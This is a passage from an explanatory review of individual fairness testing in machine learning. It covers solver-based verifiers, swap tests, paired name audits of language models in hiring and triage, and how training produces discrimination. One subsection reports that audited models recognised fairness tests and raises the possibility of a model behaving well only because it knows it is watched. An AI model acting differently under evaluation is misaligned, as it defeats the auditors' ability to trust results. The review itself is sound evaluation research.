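Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, look for one with a solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a list of mathematical conditions. They give it two copies of the same network. Both copies must receive the same non-sensitive features but different sensitive values. Write *y* and *y*′ for their final outputs, where a positive output means "approve" and a negative one means "refuse". The solver looks for an input with

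*y* > 0 and *y*′ < 0, or *y* < 0 and *y*′ > 0.

If the verifier finds a discriminatory pair, it returns that pair. If it proves that none exists, the network satisfies the strict form of individual fairness for every input within the stated limits, such as weekly hours between 1 and 100. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

The calculation can become enormous. Each unit, or neuron, in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider every combination of these two cases across all the neurons. Ten neurons give 1,024 combinations and a hundred give about 10³⁰, before counting the second copy of the network.

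Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the possible inputs into regions and simplifying the network in each. Suppose a neuron computes 2 × (years in the job) − (weekly hours) + 5. In a region with at most 5 years and at least 30 hours, the total can't exceed 10 − 30 + 5 = −15. The neuron always outputs zero there, so Fairify can remove it without changing any answer. The whole network is fair only if every region passes. When a region fails, the developer learns which kinds of applicant the unfairness affects.

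If this isn't enough, Fairify can remove neurons that stayed at zero in simulations but might not on other inputs. The proof then covers only the simplified network, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use that version. Biswas and Rajan found that the simplification reduced accuracy very little.

The same method can test broader requirements. For instance, a developer can let the two applicants' ages differ by up to five years, which brings the test closer to the general form of individual fairness. The developer can also limit the test to one group, such as people in sales jobs who work more than 50 hours a week.

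Biswas and Rajan applied Fairify to 25 networks. The solver alone could not answer the question in days, while Fairify answered most of the queries within an hour.

#### HyFair and its conflicting results

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor called HyFair. It also uses two copies of a network, but its solver searches for the largest possible difference between their scores. HyFair certifies the network as fair if that difference is at most 0.05.

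This standard concerns scores and not decisions, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lie within the tolerance even if the threshold falls between them.

Akash and colleagues ran HyFair and Fairify on 20 of the networks from the earlier work, 12 trained on census data and eight on bank data. HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of them, including five where Fairify found none. HyFair found none in two of the bank networks, BM4 and BM7, and certified both as fair, but Fairify found violations in both. At least one of the tools therefore found a violation in every network.

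The tolerance might explain the conflict over BM4, where the scores that Fairify found could have been very close together, but it can't explain the one over BM7. To compare outcomes, Akash and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 bands of 0.05 each. In BM7, changing the sensitive values produced scores in about five different bands on average for each set of non-sensitive features. Scores in the lowest and highest of five bands must be more than 0.15 apart, which is three times the tolerance.

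A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on both inputs, but a certificate depends on the solver and on how the network is described to it. Unless the two tools used different limits on the inputs, the certificate for BM7 must be wrong. Akash and colleagues warn that their certification depends on a time limit and on where the search starts, and may not guarantee fairness in general.

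#### Counting the different outcomes

The swap test records only whether an answer changes. HyFair also measures how widely the scores vary. It tries the possible sensitive values for one applicant and counts how many of the scale's 20 bands the scores fall in. A count of one means that the sensitive values make little difference.

In the 12 census networks, the highest counts averaged between 16.5 and 20 over repeated runs. In the six bank networks that Akash and colleagues had not certified, they ranged from 6 to 9. For an applicant with a count of 17, changing only the sensitive values in the record could move the score by more than 0.75, from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

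These are the worst cases that a long search could find, and some are very rare. In AC2, a census network, the search found 2,245 inputs with more than one outcome, but only about four reached the maximum count of 19. The maximum can also be high when failures of any size are uncommon. In AC7, another census network, only 0.4% of the inputs that the search generated had more than one outcome, yet the highest count was between 16 and 17.

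#### Repairs

Akash and colleagues tried two repairs. The first used a decision tree to describe the kinds of input with the highest counts, and stopped the system from scoring any input that matched. The second retrained the networks on discriminatory inputs, much as Udeshi and colleagues had done, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

They then repeated the search. Its failure rates are yields, not swap rates, but comparing them before and after a repair is still informative because the search method stayed the same.

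| Census network | Original | With refusal rules | Retrained | Retrained, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 53.3% | 68.6% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| AC2 | 87.7% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| AC8 | 57.0% | 24.1% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| AC12 | 70.8% | 0.3% | 62.8% | 47.1% |

Neither repair was reliable. The refusal rules almost eliminated failures in AC12 but made them more common in AC1. Retraining improved AC1 but made AC8 worse. It also often raised the highest number of outcomes for a single applicant, even where it reduced failures. Akash and colleagues think retraining can introduce new problems, which would need another round of testing and repair.

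Another drawback of the refusal rules is that they can cover many ordinary workers. One rule for AC2 applies to people who are not married, work up to 64 hours a week, have capital gains of at most $11,000, and belong to certain employment and nationality categories, including private employees and Americans. A lender that used such a rule would have to decide these people's applications some other way, which could also be unfair.

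### Generated inputs and real people

For tabular data such as loan applications, the swap rates from Themis, Aequitas and ADF all come from generated inputs. Uniform sampling picks rare values as often as common ones. In the census data, each of about 40 countries appears in about one input in 40, although the records come from the United States. Features also vary independently, so the inputs may include teenagers with doctorates or people who work 95 hours a week.

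The swap rate for real people could be higher or lower than the rate for uniformly sampled inputs. Suppose a classifier fails the swap test for 20% of people who work between 35 and 45 hours a week, and for nobody else. If hours run from 1 to 100, uniform sampling puts 11% of inputs in that range, which gives a swap rate of 2.2%. If 60% of real applicants work those hours, their rate is 12%. A classifier that failed only for people who work more than 80 hours would have a lower rate among real applicants than under uniform sampling.

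Galhotra and colleagues argue that generated inputs can reveal discrimination that real data misses. A lender's past customers may include nobody from a group the model treats badly, so the problem would appear only when someone from that group applied. They also accept that a company may care mainly about people like its own customers. Themis can measure a swap rate for such a population if the company supplies suitable inputs, but they didn't evaluate this use.

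In one part of their work, Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic or acceptable, and counted failures on real inputs. Random words seldom make a meaningful comment, so they started with real comments that mentioned a country, ethnic group, race or religion, using between 358 and 1,000 for each kind of term. They replaced the term with others of the same kind and checked whether the label changed.

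A comment failed if at least one replacement of its sensitive term changed its label. For countries, there were 160 possible terms. Across two datasets and two types of neural network, between 2.2% and 11.7% of the real comments that contained a sensitive term failed. The 11.7% rate was for ethnic terms in Wikipedia comments, where the other type of network had a rate of 5.2%.

The same classifiers failed far more often on inputs generated by search. When only the country name in a Wikipedia comment changed, one network changed its answer for 3.1% of the real comments and 92.1% of the altered comments that ADF produced in its second stage. Some of those alterations also changed the meaning. For example, ADF replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies" as a synonym, although it was supposed to change only the non-sensitive part of the comment.

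For tabular data, the nearest comparison so far is Barach's audit, in which resetting sex, race and age group changed 8.0% of decisions on census records. Barach reset everyone to one privileged combination, so decisions could not change for people who already had it. A full swap test would try the other combinations on everyone as well, so it would give at least as high a rate for the same model and records. Studies of fair training also report rates for real people whose records were held out of training, which a later section covers.

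Even with real records, the altered copy may describe someone who couldn't exist. The census data have a field for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only a married man's gender produces a woman listed as a husband. Akash and colleagues use simple rules to avoid some of these combinations. Without such rules, a failure may show only how the model handles a contradictory record. Also changing "husband" to "wife" would make the record consistent, but the tester would have to decide that both fields express the sensitive attribute.

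## Do large language models change their decisions when only the applicant's name changes?

The swap tests so far mostly changed a field for gender, race or age in a table. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a whole job application as text. An application seldom states the applicant's race, but it gives a name, which often suggests both race and gender. Researchers therefore run paired audits, in which they put two different names on the same application and compare the model's decisions. If only one version succeeds, the two form a discordant pair.

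### Audits of human employers

The method comes from labour economics, where researchers call it a correspondence audit. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth records to choose names that were much more common in one racial group. They dropped a few, such as Jerome and Maurice, because people in a Chicago survey did not link them to the expected race. Résumés with White-sounding names got a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for Black-sounding names.

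In a larger experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

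Neither experiment can show that an employer treated a particular applicant unfairly. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names might notice, so the applications for each job also differed in other ways. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers favoured the White names for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black names for 3.5%, but an employer who called back only Emily may have preferred her experience. Assigning names at random evens out such differences over thousands of applications, so the average gap is reliable even though individual comparisons are not. With a language model, a researcher can send the same application under different names in separate requests.

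### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the 2022 experiment to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black first and last name and the other a typically White one. The model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

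GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues describe this as larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points, but it nearly equals Kline and colleagues' main estimate.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of these nine gaps, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

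The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models in this test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, though the test included only one model from the older generation.

### Many changed decisions behind a small gap

Suppose that in *b* pairs only the White-named candidate gets a yes, and in *c* pairs only the Black-named candidate does. With *N* pairs in total,

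gap = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

share of discordant pairs = (*b* + *c*)/*N*.

The share is a swap rate for names, so it counts changes in both directions, which cancel out in the gap. The table shows the gap and the share for seven of the models. A positive gap means the decisions favoured White names.

| Model | Gap (points) | Yes only to White name | Yes only to Black name | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
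| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |

Among the other seven, the share ran from 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

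GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest gap of all 14 models, yet it changed its decision for more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Gemma-4-31B has a clear gap in favour of Black names but changed its decision for the fewest pairs. The most extreme case of opposite changes cancelling out is in the gender test, where Gemini-2.5-flash gave different answers in 3,759 of 48,048 pairs. Women did better in 1,886 of these and men in 1,873, a net difference of 13.

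The share of discordant pairs can also look small when a model accepts few people. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13% of candidates in the race test, and nearly half of those acceptances went to someone whose counterpart, identical except for the name, was rejected. In the gender test it accepted 45%, although the postings and the prompt were the same. So large a difference suggests that something besides the names affected its answers.

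### What a discordant pair cannot show

If a similarity metric ignores names, two candidates who differ only in name are at distance zero, so giving one a yes and the other a no violates individual fairness whatever the cause. The cause may be unrelated to race, since the model might have answered differently by chance or reacted to some other feature of the name.

#### Chance

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most probable next word each time, and treated the answers as deterministic. A model can still give different answers to the same request at this setting.

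*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited five models on emergency triage. It gave them descriptions of real patients from a Boston hospital, with invented first names, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Each of the 9,346 patients had a second description with a different gender and name. The audit then repeated the test after removing the name, age and gender and replacing "he" and "she" with "they". The two blinded descriptions of a patient should be identical, so any difference in their urgency levels is probably due to chance.

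| Model | Changed levels, new gender and name | Changed levels, both versions blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For Gemini-3-Flash, almost all the changes seem to come from the patient's identity. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2, the first column alone is not evidence that gender had any effect, because the models were just as inconsistent without it.

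DeepSeek-V3.1 nevertheless treated women worse. When the two versions got different urgency levels, the woman received the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man. Chance should favour neither, and in the blinded test the ratio was 1.00. The bias shows in the direction of the changes but not in their number, the reverse of what happened with GPT-5.4-mini. An audit therefore needs to count the changes in each direction and include a repeat run with nothing changed.

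#### The rest of the name

Two names that differ in racial association usually differ in other ways too, such as the social class they suggest or how rare they are. To separate the effect of race from a general sensitivity to names, an auditor can also swap two names from the same racial group. Suppose a model changes 7% of its decisions when a White name replaces a Black one. If it also changes 7% when one White name replaces another, the changed decisions give no sign that race matters. If it changes only 3%, race is the most obvious explanation for the extra four points. Race could matter even with no average gap between the groups, if the model favoured Black candidates for some jobs and White candidates for others.

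Gao and colleagues did not include this control or a repeat run, so their data cannot show how many of the 1,775 discordant pairs for GPT-5.4-mini are due to race.

Young and Matthews did include this control for two models, replacing, for example, Keisha with Aaliyah, another name common among Black women. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency level for 9.9% of patients, with no consistent shift up or down, compared with 12.0% when gender changed as well. Gemini-3-Flash changed its level for 18.5%, more than the 11.7% when both name and gender changed. But the researchers ran the name control through a different online service and compared the answers with those from the original service. Three different changes tested this way all gave rates of 18–19%, so switching services may account for much of the result.

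The evidence that names work mainly as signals of race and gender is better for human employers than for language models. Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference in contact rates between first names associated with the same race and sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the typical education of mothers who chose each name as a measure of class, and found little relationship between it and callbacks.

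#### Unstable cases

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *Bias in the Tails*, a study of nearly a million résumé summaries. Four models summarised each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, then summarised it again under the same names. The last sentence of each summary assessed how well the candidate suited the job.

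Changing the name usually made little difference to the tone of that sentence. When it made an unusually large difference, rerunning the model with the same name also did so in 72–88% of cases. Most of the large shifts therefore occurred for candidates for whom the tone varied widely even when the name stayed the same. Race still seemed to matter somewhat, because swapping names within a racial group was less likely to produce a large shift than swapping names between groups in seven of eight comparisons.

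Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the candidates from 1 to 10, with a hypothetical cut-off at 6. When the scoring models were given the original résumés, some groups consistently did better than others. When they were given only the last sentence of a summary written by the model Gemma, the differences between groups almost disappeared, but individual decisions became less stable. The share of name pairs that landed on opposite sides of the cut-off rose from 5.6% to 8.8% for one scoring model and from 2.9% to 10.2% for the other. The researchers call this "symmetric instability" and note that comparing group averages would miss it.

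### A null result in hiring, lending and triage

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two open (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). In each field, they put 40 names on each of 12 profiles and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants.

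They planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and format. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half the difference in the charity benchmark. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded gaps above half a percentage point. Seven of the nine significant gaps that Gao and colleagues found were larger.

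These are again comparisons of averages, which could hide changes in opposite directions. That seems unlikely for the 2,400 yes-or-no hiring decisions, because the interval would probably have been much wider if names had reversed even 2% or 3% of them. The decisions may have been stable partly because few of the 12 profiles were close to a model's threshold. Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings, so their study included many more close decisions that a name could change.

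#### What the study could detect

A null result means little if the test could not have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran calculated the smallest average difference that each test had an 80% chance of detecting. For hiring, that difference was about half a percentage point in yes-or-no decisions and 0.064 points in ratings.

The ranking tests were less able to detect small differences. The largest penalty in the charity benchmark was 0.067 positions, but the hiring test could at first detect only differences of 0.25 positions or more. After adding 12,000 ranked applications, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty above 0.052 positions. The detection limits for lending and triage stayed at 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the charity benchmark's could go undetected there.

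They also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.05 as 0.03, though the margin of error for the smaller one included zero.

In a further check, the researchers reworded the instructions, and Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But the Black names in this part of the study happened to be on weaker applications. When each application appeared equally often with names from each group, the difference disappeared.

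#### The order of the list

In the rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The margin of error is too wide to tell which effect is larger, but they are at least comparable. An applicant's place on the list, like her name, has nothing to do with merit, so a lender or employer that relies on such rankings would treat identical applicants differently even if the model ignored names.

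#### Models that recognise the test

A model might behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. When the request had listed the same profile under four names associated with different races, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When they were given no options, they described it that way 89% of the time.

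The models also ranked the four identical applicants equal in every such request. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called 89% of those requests fairness tests too. The equal rankings therefore don't show that the models were hiding a preference. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the correct answer for identical applicants, so such a transparent test can't show how a model treats applicants who really differ.

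For this reason, the ranking results above come from disguised requests, in which the four applicants also differed in quality. When given a list of options, the models labeled 70% of these requests as fairness tests, but they also labeled 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast that way. Without a list, they labeled only 2% of the disguised requests as fairness tests, so the options evidently suggested the answer.

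When applications were shown one at a time, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, no model's output mentioned unprompted that the task was a fairness test. The small gaps in that audit are therefore unlikely to be due to models recognising the test, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Fuller prompts and other signals

Vohra and Ravikiran used short, simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such prompts can make a model look fairer than it is. They tested several open models and commercial ones including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and always told the models not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple prompts, but adding a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced gaps in interview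 rates of up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

The effect runs in the same direction as in most of the later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but its size is far from the null result of 2026. Because the two studies used different models and different prompts, they don't show whether the newer models would stay neutral in a fuller prompt.

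Results from other recent audits also differ. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese-style résumés and found that all five models it tested favoured women, even when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covered 3,000 cases in ten fields and found that GLM-5 changed 1.1% of its decisions, while its successor, GLM-5.1, gave different decisions in 5.9% of pairs in the hiring audit. The two figures are hard to compare because the swaps behind the 1.1% figure changed credentials as well as names, such as replacing a degree from MIT with one from a state university.

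Names are only one way to signal a demographic group, and other signals can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several cues for the same groups and found they were not interchangeable. According to the literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), that comparison used 14.8 million prompts, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. The same review cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. So an audit that finds no effect of names can't rule out an effect of race.

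Deleting the name from a résumé leaves other signals of the applicant's background, just as deleting a race field from a table leaves its proxies. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni group. Some models favoured candidates from Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, over those from Georgetown or Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymous résumés that suggested a background through languages, activities and hobbies, such as Tamil and classical Indian dance. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models inferred applicants' backgrounds from the prose of nameless résumés with an overall success rate of 75.7%.

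A model can infer an applicant's background from their name without using it in its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames that were elite, common, or rare but not elite. When asked directly, seven of the eight linked elite surnames to prestigious schools and universities significantly more than common surnames. But when the models scored applicants who differed only in surname, most gave elite and common surnames nearly the same scores. The models that made the strongest link did not reliably show the largest difference in scores.

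The study also compared each surname with no name at all. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when a surname was visible, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. An audit that only compared elite with common surnames would have missed nearly all of this effect, because both applicants in each pair lost about the same number of points.

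## Why does ordinary training produce these violations?

When a model treats people differently by race or gender, the difference usually comes from training, which fits the model to past records. Developers rarely tell a model to do this. Most of what researchers know about the causes comes from classifiers trained on tables of data, and little from language models.

### Training compares nobody

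Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over *n* past cases,

(1/*n*) × the sum over all cases *i* of loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the recorded outcome, or label, and the loss grows as the prediction moves away from it. Each term concerns one person, so the total contains no penalty for giving two similar people different answers. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, make this point about decision trees. Training picks the questions that best separate the recorded outcomes, while individual fairness doesn't depend on whether any answer is correct.

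A trained model uses the sensitive attribute if doing so improves the fit. Under the usual log loss, the best possible prediction for a person is the share of positive labels among people with the same *x* and *a*. If that share differs between men and women who are otherwise alike, the best model has to use gender. This is true whether the difference arises because women repay more often for reasons the form doesn't record or because loan officers refused women unfairly.

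Suppose that loan officers used to approve 50% of women and 60% of otherwise identical men, and that a lender trains a logistic regression to predict their decisions. The model adds up an applicant's features to get the log-odds of approval, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of approval. The officers' log-odds were ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for these women and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 for these men. If the officers favoured men by the same amount on this scale at every level of qualification, the model learns

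log-odds = *s* + 0.4*a*,

where *a* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and *s* is the total from all the other features.

The lender approves anyone whose *p* is at least 0.5, which means log-odds of at least zero. An applicant with *s* = −0.2 gets a probability of 45% as a woman and 55% as a man, so the lender would approve this applicant only as a man. In the swap test, the decision changes for everyone with *s* between −0.4 and 0. If *s* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, that is 7.9% of people. With a standard deviation of 4, it is 4.0%, because fewer people are close to the threshold, although gender has the same effect on the log-odds.

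Near the threshold, the gap between women and men is larger in the model's decisions than in the officers'. The officers approved 45% of women and 55% of men with *s* = −0.2, while the model approves none of these women and all of these men. At *s* = 2, the officers approved 88% of women and 92% of men, and the model approves everyone.

#### Evidence from experiments

Sensitive features can make a model more accurate. In *LimeOut* (2020), a random forest trained on the Adult census data was 83.49% accurate with every feature and 81.6% accurate without race, sex and marital status. But an ensemble in which those features had less influence reached 83.86%, so a model may be able to rely on them less without losing accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't favor such a model unless it also fits the data better.

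Stopping a model from using one attribute can increase its use of another. In an experiment on medical records of people with diabetes, *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) penalised a network for using race, and discrimination by gender increased. The paper's explanation is that training replaces the lost information with whatever else predicts the label. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) notes that minimising the loss can bring an attribute's influence back through proxies even when the attribute has been removed from the data.

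Zhang and Sun name historical discrimination in datasets as a major cause of unfair classification. *FairFLRep* (2025) adds that networks may also develop associations beyond those in the labels. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) tests the role of labels most directly. It looks for a few training labels whose alteration would change the network's prediction for a given person. It found such sets of labels with only small changes to the data.

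This shows that labels can decide an individual case. Researchers don't yet know how many real violations come from biased labels, because real datasets don't mark which labels are biased. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, points out that no theory can yet predict from a dataset how biased a model trained on it will be.

### Attributes that matter only in combination

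In the logistic regression above, being a man adds 0.4 to the log-odds, whatever the applicant's other features. A more flexible model can give gender a large effect for some people and none for others. A decision tree might split on gender only for applicants with long working hours and small savings. For neural networks, *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (2020) measures the effect as the partial derivative of the prediction with respect to the attribute, and warns that small changes in other features can raise or lower this derivative by any amount.

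In Ceragioli and Primiero's 680 past cases, gender and age group predict the outcome only in combination. A logistic regression with both attributes but no term for their combination returns 79% for everyone, because its predictions have to match the recorded rates for women, men, the young and the old. A decision tree that splits on both attributes returns 90% for young women and older men and 75% for everyone else. If the threshold is 80%, the swap rate for gender is zero for the logistic regression and 100% for the tree. The tree also fits the records better, so training that could produce either model would produce the tree.

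So flexibility can create violations, but it is much less clear whether it explains the high swap rates of forests and other ensembles. In the Aequitas study, a random forest failed about 18 times as often as a single tree. In a case study of students' scores, *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) found that a random forest discriminated under more combinations of features than XGBoost, another ensemble of trees. But in the Themis study, logistic regression had the highest rates among the ordinary classifiers, although it was one of the least flexible.

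Ranzato and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested forests and single trees on the same held-out records. A record passed if the model's answer stayed the same when the sensitive attribute changed and numerical features shifted slightly, such as by up to four years of age in the census data. They also trained smaller trees by limiting the depth and requiring more cases at each end point, changing nothing else in the training.

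| Data | Random forest passes | Single tree passes | Smaller tree passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.5% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Communities and Crime | 32.1% | 24.3% | 60.7% |
| German Credit | 90.0% | 57.5% | 86.0% |
| Health | 2.9% | 80.0% | 93.6% |

The forests were about as fair as the single trees or fairer on four of the five datasets. The forest was much less fair only on Health, a set of medical and insurance records. One guess is that each tree in a random forest is trained without some of the features, which forces some trees to rely on the sensitive ones, but this doesn't explain why the other four datasets show no such effect.

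The smaller trees are the best experimental evidence that complexity matters. On average, 70% of records passed the test, compared with 52% for the ordinary trees, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Two things weaken this result. The test mixes changes in the sensitive attribute with small numerical shifts, so we can't tell how much of the gain concerns the attribute. Also, a very small tree is close to giving everyone the same answer. On German Credit, the smaller tree had four end points and was 73.5% accurate, while predicting good credit for everyone would have been 71% accurate.

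Other studies disagree about the effect of complexity, partly because they measured different things. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that trees with one or two levels treated groups more equally than deeper trees did, and that the inequality levelled off as complexity increased. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) found that more complex models had smaller gaps in error rates between men and women on the Adult data. Neither measured swap rates. Zhao and Ng varied a network's hidden layers from one to three and found little change in their neighbourhood-average score, but they trained with a fairness penalty, which may have hidden any effect.

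### Gaps in the records

The training loss is computed only on recorded cases, so it would stay the same if the model changed its answer for an applicant who matches nobody in the records. The records alone therefore can't determine that answer. The German Credit dataset has 1,000 people and 20 features. Even if each feature had just two values, there would be about a million possible applicants, and the records could cover at most 0.1% of them. For the other applicants, the answer depends on the type of model and, in a neural network, partly on the random weights it started from.

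Having few records for one group can produce violations even if the labels are fair. Suppose that men and women of a certain type both repay 55% of the time, and that the records contain 10,000 such men but only 25 such women. A model that estimates each rate separately will get the men's rate almost right. But there is a 31% chance that 12 or fewer of the 25 women repaid, which would put their estimated rate below 50%. A lender with a threshold of 50% would then approve the men and refuse the women. With 400 women in the records, the chance of an estimate below 50% would be about 2%. *FairFLRep* describes a related problem, in which training reduces the overall error but makes predictions worse for groups with few or unreliable records.

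We can only guess how much of the measured discrimination comes from such gaps. If they were the main cause, models should fail far more often on random inputs, many of which describe unusual people, than on real ones. The figures for gender in the census data don't show this. Ranzato and colleagues' forest failed a plain swap test for 8.3% of real people, and the forest in the Aequitas study failed for 8.84% of random inputs. The comparison is weak because the forests were different. Running both kinds of input through one model would settle the question for that model.

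Failures on real records can also be very common. In the same plain swap test, the forest for German Credit failed for 8.5% of people when gender changed, and the one for COMPAS failed for 52% when race changed. On Health, where the researchers treated both gender and age group as sensitive, the rate was 92%. The task was to predict ten-year mortality, so age group was probably a strong predictor, and fitting the labels would by itself favor using it.

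### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when records are plentiful, several models may fit them about equally well. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) call it "predictive multiplicity" when such models give some people conflicting predictions. They measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched from the best model to another of nearly equal accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one such model.

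Their simplest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. People with exactly one of the features have the positive outcome. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, and four classifiers tie for the best accuracy, 75%. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Nobody gets the same answer from all four, so the ambiguity is 100%.

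Suppose the first feature is gender. All four classifiers then have a swap rate of 50%, but two fail only for people who have the second feature, and the other two fail only for people who lack it. The data give no reason to prefer any of the four, so an arbitrary choice between them decides who faces discrimination.

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities for linear classifiers on eight American datasets about reoffending and missed court dates. They counted a model as competing if its error rate was at most one percentage point above the best model's. For rearrest in the COMPAS data, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. When the models predicted violent rearrest, the prediction depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

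These are worst cases that a program found by searching all linear classifiers for disagreement. Training 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, as a developer might, produced an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same COMPAS data.

The weight on a sensitive attribute can vary between these models too. Two of the COMPAS classifiers had the same error rates, 32.7% on the training records and 33.4% on the test records, but the weight for being female was −16.3 in one and −9.7 in the other. Two models can also make identical yes-or-no predictions but give the same person different risk scores, such as 9.3% and 40.0% in an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022).

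Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When two yes-or-no predictions conflict, one of them must be wrong, so the share of conflicts can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. If the best model has an error rate *R* and the other is at most ε worse, the discrepancy is at most 2*R* + ε. If the best model has 5% error and ε = 1%, the limit is 11%. For the COMPAS model the limit is about 66%, far above the 17% that the search found.

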